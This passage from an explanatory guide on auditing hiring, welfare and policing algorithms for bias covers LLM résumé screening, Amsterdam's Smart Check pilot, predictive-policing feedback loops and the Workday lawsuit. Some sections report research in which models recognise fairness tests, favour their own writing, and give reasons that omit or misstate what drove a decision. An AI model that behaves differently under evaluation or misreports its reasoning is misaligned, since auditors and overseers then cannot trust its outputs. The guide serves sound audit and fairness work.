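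The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case. The male name, title and pronouns did so in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert. An auditor who changed the wording together with the name, title and pronouns could not have separated their effects.

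In medicine, Young and Matthews found no significant difference in 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The evidence on treatment is weaker because one part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

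### Why a simple prompt can miss a gap

Most of these tests used short prompts, while a real employer might add a job description, company values and a limit on the number of interviews. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such details can affect the results. They used 111 information technology résumés and told the models in every prompt not to discriminate.

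With a simple prompt, the four open models tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture increased the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

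Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, although it had seemed a likely cause of the gap. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Testing only the simple prompt would not have revealed these results.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and mostly turned reasoning off, so their results don't show whether newer models would react to company details in the same way. An employer needs to test the prompt it uses, and test again when the prompt or model changes.

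A model may also recognise an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups, and the models always declared a tie. When asked later about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of differing quality. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But real applicants are never identical, so the ties are weak evidence of how a model would rank them.

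Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias did not work reliably, so they changed the open models' internal calculations instead. They compared the numbers inside a model when it processed text about people of different races, found the direction in which those numbers differed, and shifted the numbers for each new case to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for sex. This brought every gap between groups below 2.5 points, although one model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points.

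The fix also greatly reduced the models' preference for candidates who belonged to an alumni group from a historically Black college. Membership is a less direct signal of race, and the researchers had not used colleges to build the fix. This suggests that the models were reacting to race and not only to the colleges' reputations. Customers of commercial models usually cannot make such changes, so they have to rely on testing or on the developer.

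### When polish counts as ability

A résumé's style can affect the score a language model gives it, even when the facts stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote 102 invented résumés by padding them, turning lists into paragraphs, polishing the prose or disturbing the layout. These changes altered the results of 29% to 46% of comparisons between candidates, counting changes to or from a tie. The six models tested were small and mostly from 2024, so larger and newer models may be less sensitive to style.

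Applicants increasingly use language models to polish their writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this helps them when a similar model does the screening. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools were common and had models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

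After the researchers adjusted for features of the writing such as length and tone, GPT-4o still chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, a gap of 82 percentage points. For the other large models, the gap was at least 67 points. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

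The adjustment may have missed some real differences in quality, so the researchers asked 18 people to judge a sample of the summaries. Models still favoured their own summaries when people preferred the human-written ones. This supports the finding, though each comparison had only three judges.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that models favour their own answers mainly because they wrote them. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may be unable to judge other answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer partly by chance. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own wrong answer over a better one, then repeated the test with another model's wrong answer in place of its own. On average, the rate in the second test accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Some models still favoured their own answers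 after this correction.

Those tests covered tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarising news, not hiring. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's résumé summaries to its own, so it may favour machine-written prose in general. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which models favoured other models that behave like them. Researchers disagree about the cause, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Models may recognise their own writing or simply favour text they find predictable. Either way, an applicant who writes without AI could lose out to an equally able one who uses it.

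Telling the models to ignore who wrote a summary reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Taking a majority vote with two much smaller models reduced the preferences to 30 and 23. But weak models may also be poor judges of ability, so an employer should check that the combined vote still picks the better candidate. For many jobs it would be simpler to remove the summary and score only the qualifications.

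### Labels written by language models

Organisations can also use a language model to label thousands of old records, then train a cheaper model on the labels. Any bias in the first model becomes label bias in the second.

Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 qualified applicants, and the language model labels 900 of them in group A and 800 in group B as qualified. A second model that reproduces these labels perfectly will score 100% in an ordinary accuracy test against those labels, but will miss 10% of qualified people in group A and 20% in group B. In the breast tumour study described earlier, training on machine-made labels caused this kind of harm by widening the real gap between age groups.

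Chew and colleagues distinguish human labellers' passing errors from their lasting habits, and a similar distinction applies to language models. Running a model several times averages out random variation in its answers but not its consistent tendencies. Such a tendency can affect every record, whereas one human labeller's habit may affect only a few hundred. Using several models helps only if their tendencies differ.

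The errors can also enter through a summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines language models that summarise résumés before another step evaluates them. Changing the applicant's name could change how favourably the summary described the same career, and these differences were linked to disagreement in the later hiring evaluations. An auditor who tested only the final step, using finished summaries, would miss the name's effect on the summaries.

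To check the language model's labels, the auditor can again ask experts to judge a random sample from each group, then compare the model's errors by group. The auditor can keep the expert labels for testing the second model. A paired test can also show whether changing a name changes the language model's labels, but it cannot detect a mistake that affects both versions equally.

### What bias benchmarks measure

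Developers often report a model's score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions. Some count, for example, how often a model links "engineer" with "he", which may reveal a stereotype but does not measure who gets an interview. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models that passed direct tests of bias still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

Other benchmarks have more basic faults. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, cite a review that found typing errors, missing words and comparisons between groups that were not comparable. They argue that designers often go straight from a broad idea of unfairness to a score, without first defining what they want to measure. They propose defining three things:

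- the benefit or harm, such as an interview
- the *morally arbitrary factors*, which should make no difference, such as race
- the *morally decisive factors*, which can justify different treatment, such as a required licence

Under one definition, a system is fair if people with the same decisive factors have the same chances of each benefit or harm, whatever their arbitrary factors. People may disagree about whether a factor is decisive or arbitrary. Polished writing is relevant to an editing job but probably not to a warehouse job, so the same score gap could be fair for the first and unfair for the second. A general benchmark cannot establish which factors are decisive for every employer.

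An auditor can put these three questions to any benchmark a vendor cites. A good score is weak evidence if the benchmark measures a different benefit or harm from the one at stake in the organisation's decision. A paired test on the organisation's own cases is closer to that decision, but it can show that names do not matter and still miss unnecessary criteria that exclude a group, such as a requirement for unbroken employment.

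### Whether a model's reasons explain its decision

The reason a language model writes for a decision may leave out what affected that decision, even though the ability to give reasons makes these models look easier to audit than older systems. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and found no mention of either.

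The reasons a model gives for its choice can also be false. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and allowed them to choose neither. The models sometimes described the two as equal but still picked one, giving reasons such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

The reasons a model gives are still useful because an auditor can check them against the file. If the stated reason is that an applicant lacks a licence, but the file contains one, staff can correct the error before deciding. If the licence is missing, the auditor can add one to a copy of the application and run it again. If the model still rejects the applicant, the missing licence was not enough to explain the decision. The auditor should repeat this test on many files, since a single changed answer may be due to chance.

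## Checking the system in use

A decision system can pass every earlier check and still go wrong in use. The people it scores may differ from those in the test records, perhaps because benefit rules or the job market have changed. Staff who see a score may defer to it or stop looking for things it leaves out. The system's decisions can also affect the data that later versions learn from, creating a feedback loop. An auditor therefore has to test the system again on live cases.

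### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare benefits, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. This can delay the benefits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening of social assistance applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people but find more of the applications with serious errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

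Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw followed the Amsterdam project with the city's cooperation. They published their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and a technical analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data and sent them the totals.

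Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be proxy features. It also chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". One employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register.

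The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that staff had used subjective judgement when labelling these cases, which creates a risk of label bias. The cases were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

A difference this large changes what a score means. Suppose that half the training cases deserve investigation and that a score of 0.56 is an accurate probability for them. The odds are then 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of live applications deserve investigation and nothing else has changed, the odds fall to 1.27 × (7 ÷ 93) = 0.096. That is a probability of about 9%, so staff would be investigating people who very probably had done nothing wrong.

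### The bias that disappeared in testing

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To spread needless investigations evenly, the city compared the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. The table shows this measure for the original model, along with three others.

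| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city measured wrongful flags among all applicants, and by that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as needing no investigation. Among flagged applicants, the share wrongly flagged was higher for Dutch applicants.

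The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each training record counted. Suppose the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western nationality, and that 40 of the Western group and 60 of the non-Western group are labelled investigation-worthy. If each of those 40 Western records counts as 1.25 people and each of those 60 non-Western records counts as 0.83, both groups have 50 people with the label. If the remaining Western records count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western records as 1.25, both groups also have 50 people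 without it. The model can then no longer learn a link between nationality and the label.

After this *reweighting*, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the city had not tried to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unequal treatment of migrant women.

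### A different bias in the live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The reporters found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without, a difference the city had not checked for. Investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

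The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because sources disagree about whether they screened the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare. According to the city's public description, too, staff checked applications only after the model had labelled them. If that is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

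The unrepresentative training data probably explain why the model flagged so many people. A higher threshold would have fixed that, but not necessarily the new bias. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but this would not directly explain the change for women, because the city had not reweighted by sex.

The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged against 80 men. The z-test described earlier gives 1.4 for this difference, which chance could easily produce. If the pilot wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% gap would give a z of 2.1, which is just statistically significant. A pilot of this size can detect a large gap between big groups, but it is too small to detect a moderate gap between small groups.

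Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

### Whether the experiment failed

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the pilot as a failure of the whole approach. Amsterdam had used an explainable model, tested it for bias, and consulted experts and welfare recipients, yet the model was still biased and ineffective. In March 2022, the recipients' advisory council had called for the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

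The pilot can also be seen as a safeguard that worked. The city limited the number of applicants, measured errors by group, and stopped within months of finding a problem. By contrast, the Dutch government, which used an algorithm to create risk profiles, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years.

The second reading is right about the pilot, although people wrongly flagged during it could still face real scrutiny. The first is right about the earlier tests, which gave the city confidence in a model trained on subjective labels and on data that barely resembled the city's applicants. But another city could avoid these faults, so the case does not prove that every welfare model will fail.

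Bias remained after Amsterdam ended the pilot, because the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back to the old process was also a decision, and that the process had its own biases. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

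### How patrols can create their own evidence

Smart Check did not run long enough to learn from its own investigations, but other systems do learn from past cases as they operate. *Algorithms*, a page by the Dutch benefits agency SVB, describes a model that learns continuously from cases in which people had to repay money. If the agency found those cases mainly by checking people the model had selected, the model would learn little about everyone else, and a feedback loop could develop.

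Predictive policing programs are the best-studied example. They use crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as draws from an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two districts the crime was recorded in. The police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

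Suppose that North and South have equal amounts of crime, but the police start with three records from North and one from South. To keep the example short, every patrol finds one crime. One possible run looks like this:

| Day | Chance of patrolling North | District patrolled | Records from North afterwards | Records from South afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | North | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | North | 5 | 1 |
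| 3 | 83% | South | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 71% | North | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 75% | North | 7 | 2 |

After five days, the chance of patrolling North is 78%. The records show only where the police have been, although they appear to confirm that North has more crime.

Each new record changes the proportions less than the one before, so the share of patrols eventually settles. The final share is random and depends on the starting records. If North starts with three records and the other district with one, North's final share averages 75%, and it has a 7 in 8 chance of getting more than half of the patrols. If each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely. The police never learn that the districts are the same, however long they collect data.

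Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, because officers there record slightly more crimes per visit and those records lead to more visits.

Crimes that residents report can weaken the feedback loop, because reports come from both districts wherever the police are, but they do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. It received all of them when the police counted only crimes they had discovered, and the split was still wrong when reported crimes counted as much as discovered ones.

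The proposed correction is to discard some records from heavily patrolled areas. The chance of keeping a crime that a patrol discovered should equal the share of patrols that went to the other district. Suppose 75 of 100 patrols go to North, 25 go to South, and each patrol finds one crime. The police would keep a quarter of North's 75 records and three quarters of South's 25. That leaves about 19 from each, which correctly shows that the districts have equal crime. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols increase has a similar effect without discarding data. Crimes that residents report don't need this reduction, because they do not depend on patrols.

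In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this correction moved the predictions close to the true crime shares, though they still varied a lot. The correction assumes that patrols discover crime equally well everywhere. If officers search people in North more aggressively, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there. It also works only if the police record how they found each crime and where they patrolled.

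### What a field trial in Los Angeles found

The urn is a simplified model, so real patrols might not behave the same way. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a randomised trial run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas to patrol when they had spare time on shift. An algorithm chose the areas on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which had chosen them.

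The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when it did not (p = 0.70 across the divisions and p = 0.40 inside the target areas). Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm days, broadly in line with the greater amount of crime there, but total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

The trial is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to this algorithm's map did not greatly change who was arrested. It could not show whether arrests were already biased, because any bias common to both maps would cancel out. It also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

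The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report, rather than drug arrests, which depend heavily on where officers look. The two kinds of day also alternated within the same divisions, so a distortion that built up in the crime records over several months could have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or focus on crimes where officers have more discretion. Their result therefore does not contradict the urn model, whose strongest predictions are about such systems.

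### When people review recommendations

Organisations often rely on human review to catch a system's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The evidence that such review prevents bias is weak. At the hospital that ranked patients by cost, for example, human review left most of the bias in place.

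In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how biased recommendations affect hiring. They recruited 528 people online and analysed 1,526 decisions about 16 jobs. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Two White candidates and two Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models.

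The table shows the results for high-status jobs. Because participants had to choose three people, they nearly always had to favour one group.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
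| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Some recommendations swayed even people who said the advice was poor or unimportant to them. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

The experiment was a hard test of human review because the four main candidates were equally qualified. Participants had no better evidence to weigh against the recommendation, and they lost nothing by following it. Real recruiters can sometimes see that the system has ranked a weaker candidate higher, and they may also have more time and be accountable for the result. But they often have to choose quickly between similar candidates, and the study suggests that a reviewer in those conditions will mostly pass the bias on.

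Professionals did not do much better in another experiment, in which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions. The staff were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and EU Policy Lab (2025) notes that people's existing biases still influenced decisions. Making the recommendations fairer therefore helped more than relying on people to notice unfair ones.

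Review can work when mistakes are visible and the reviewer has information the model lacks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* refers to child welfare staff who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of how the algorithm worked and using it for some time. Explanations alone are therefore not a dependable remedy.

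Training has shown some promise. In the hiring study, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Choices that went against racial stereotypes became about 13% more common. But none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant, so an employer should not rely on this effect.

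A more promising approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, since participants in the hiring study treated the groups equally when they chose without a recommendation. The organisation can also test its reviewers by adding made-up cases with wrong recommendations to their work. If reviewers catch 9 in 10 errors that harm one group but only 5 in 10 that harm another, the review itself is adding bias.

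### Monitoring a system from its first day

A pilot should run beside the existing process on the same cases. At first, staff should decide as usual while the organisation stores the model's scores out of sight. Investigators then examine every application that either the model or a caseworker flagged, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing who flagged what. In an invented pilot with 2,000 applications, the results might look like this:

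| Flagged by | Applications | Investigated | Problems found | Estimated problems in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Model only | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Caseworker only | 80 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Neither | 1,760 | 176 | 4 | 40 |

The model found 76 of an estimated 148 problems and wrongly flagged 84 people. Caseworkers found 68 and wrongly flagged 72. The model is not clearly better, because it found 8 more problems but also wrongly flagged 12 more people. The organisation should repeat the calculation for each group. In a second stage of the pilot, it can show staff the scores and measure how their decisions change.

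The random sample should continue after the launch, for the same reason that the IRS audits some tax returns at random. In a 2024 letter to its council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam said it would test adding random checks to the suspicion-based checks in its human process, to find out whether bias played a role. The British benefits department also mixes random cases into the work of staff who review its model's referrals. Random checks burden people nobody suspects, so they should start with documents rather than a home visit.

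Each record should show whether the case came from the model, a member of staff or the random sample. Developers can then correct for the system's own choices when they retrain it. Every month, the organisation should compare new applicants with the training data, including the share flagged and the share of flags that proved right. In Amsterdam, this would have shown within weeks that the threshold was too low.

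Staff should log every override, meaning a decision that goes against the recommendation, with the reason and the time they spent on the case. A very low override rate may mean the model is good or that nobody is really checking it. To tell the difference, the auditor can have someone else review a sample of the accepted recommendations. If staff override recommendations more often for one group, the auditor should check whether the model was wrong more often about that group or staff treated that group more leniently.

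Appeals and complaints can reveal mistakes that the organisation did not think to measure, but only if staff classify them usefully. Gemeente Amsterdam counted 301 complaints about how its staff had treated people in its work and income services between 2021 and 2023, but did not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject description, which is little evidence of how many people felt discriminated against. An organisation should record the decision, the person's group and the outcome for each appeal. A low number of appeals from a group does not by itself show that the system treats the group fairly, because its members may not know that they can appeal or may be afraid to.

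Before it sees any results, the organisation should set the limits at which it would stop the system, while nobody yet has a reason to defend it. For a welfare model, it might pause if the model wrongly flags any large group at more than 1.25 times the rate of another, or if total investigations rise above their earlier level. It should also calculate how many cases it needs to detect such a gap, and extend the pilot or combine several months of results if it has too few.

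Repeated checks create false alarms, just as testing many groups does. With an independent test every month at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Testing at a stricter level of about 0.4% (5% ÷ 12) brings the yearly risk back to about 5%, but makes real problems harder to detect. One compromise is to investigate when a result is significant at the 5% level and stop using the system when it is significant at the stricter level. Serious harm to even one person may justify stopping without a statistical test.

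The plan should also name the process that will replace the system if it stops. The organisation needs to test that process for bias too, so that it knows whether switching back will make decisions fairer.

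## Organising an audit and meeting legal duties

Audit checks happen only if specific people have the time, data and authority to do them. The law sometimes requires this work, but most of it depends on how the organisation assigns responsibility.

### Assigning the work

The organisation first needs an inventory of its decision systems. This should include simple rules as well as models, since Robodebt used no machine learning. Each entry should give the decision, the label, the version, the threshold and the number of people affected each year.

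An inventory of AI systems needs more detail than the vendor's name. A lawsuit against Workday, a business software company, concerns three features for screening job applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of court filings, reports that, according to Workday, two different companies built the features and each customer chooses which to switch on. An inventory that listed only "Workday" would not show whether a model had scored any applicants.

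Each system needs a named owner with the power to pause it. The owner should be required to answer the auditor's findings in writing by a fixed date, and to stop the system if it crosses any limit set in advance.

The auditor needs past decisions, scores, later outcomes and, under separate access controls, protected characteristics. If a vendor supplies the model, the contract should specify the label the model was trained to predict, let the customer test the model on its own cases, and require notice before the vendor changes it. It should also require a log of each person scored and the model version used.

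The auditor should report to someone senior to the system's owner, and the auditor's pay and next contract should not depend on the result. Other staff also need a safe way to raise concerns. At St George's, two lecturers reported the biased admissions program.

The organisation should consult affected people before it chooses its measures. They can explain how a wrong decision would harm them and which groups an auditor might overlook. They may also object to having the system at all, as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients did. The organisation should record these objections and its answers.

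The organisation should record each important choice, the alternatives it rejected and the reasons. Without this record, a later auditor cannot tell whether anyone looked for a better label or a less discriminatory model. Companies may hesitate to keep such records because opponents could use them in court. Some have their lawyers commission the audit in the hope of keeping it confidential. Confidentiality can make staff more candid, but it also keeps the findings from the people the system is used to assess.

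### Who should carry out the audit

| Auditor | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | Usually the fullest, and continuous | Their careers depend on the organisation |
| A firm the organisation pays | Whatever the contract allows | It wants to be hired again |
| Independent researchers, journalists or regulators | Whatever the organisation grants or the law compels | They can publish bad news, but may prefer striking findings |

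Pymetrics, which screens job applicants with games, has undergone all three kinds of audit. Its own pooled analysis and an outside study it funded both reached favourable results, but the independent study by Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact when it analysed positions separately.

This does not prove that funding changed the findings, because the three studies addressed different questions. It does show how much the findings depend on who chooses the question. The funded researchers also saw how the company built particular models, which the independent researchers could not.

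The independent study's data agreement is a useful template. It barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research, while confidentiality terms protected the company's proprietary information. But the agreement needed the company's consent, which a vendor with something to hide could have refused, and access ended on 31 December 2025.

A commissioned audit can mislead buyers when it covers only part of what a vendor sells. In 2021, HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised a favourable audit by the consultancy ORCAA that had examined only its ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Buyers should ask for the full report and check that it covers the product and version they are being offered and the job they would use it for.

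Internal staff are best placed to run routine checks, since they can see each change as it happens. For systems that affect many people or impose penalties, an outsider should repeat the most important tests and be free to publish the results.

### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first American jurisdiction to require bias audits of hiring tools. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion.

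An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor beyond the audit itself. The employer must post a summary of the results, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

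The audit consists mainly of impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because city rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor, is the only factor, or can overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its own tool falls outside this definition, and outsiders cannot check. A missing report could therefore mean either a violation or an exempt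 tool, which the researchers call "null compliance".

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The comptroller recommended fixing the complaints process and looking for violations without waiting for complaints.

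Candidates seldom know what tool rejected them, so they are poorly placed to complain. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties were still up to $1,500 per violation per day in November 2026. A year-long violation could therefore cost over $500,000, but an employer that expects no inspection may think publishing a bad ratio is riskier than not complying.

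The law has produced some published statistics that would not otherwise exist. A stronger law would require employers to register every screening tool, including those they consider exempt, and give the regulator access to the data behind each audit.

### A lawsuit against a hiring vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for how its software screens other companies' applicants. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

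Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions and assess only qualifications, not protected traits.

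Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. Software that merely carried out an employer's own instructions, such as a spreadsheet filter, would not make its vendor an agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the claims about unequal effects proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

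In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, so that other applicants could hear about it and join. More than 15,000 have joined.

Lin issued her next major ruling on 22 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin rejected this argument because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxy features such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

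The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

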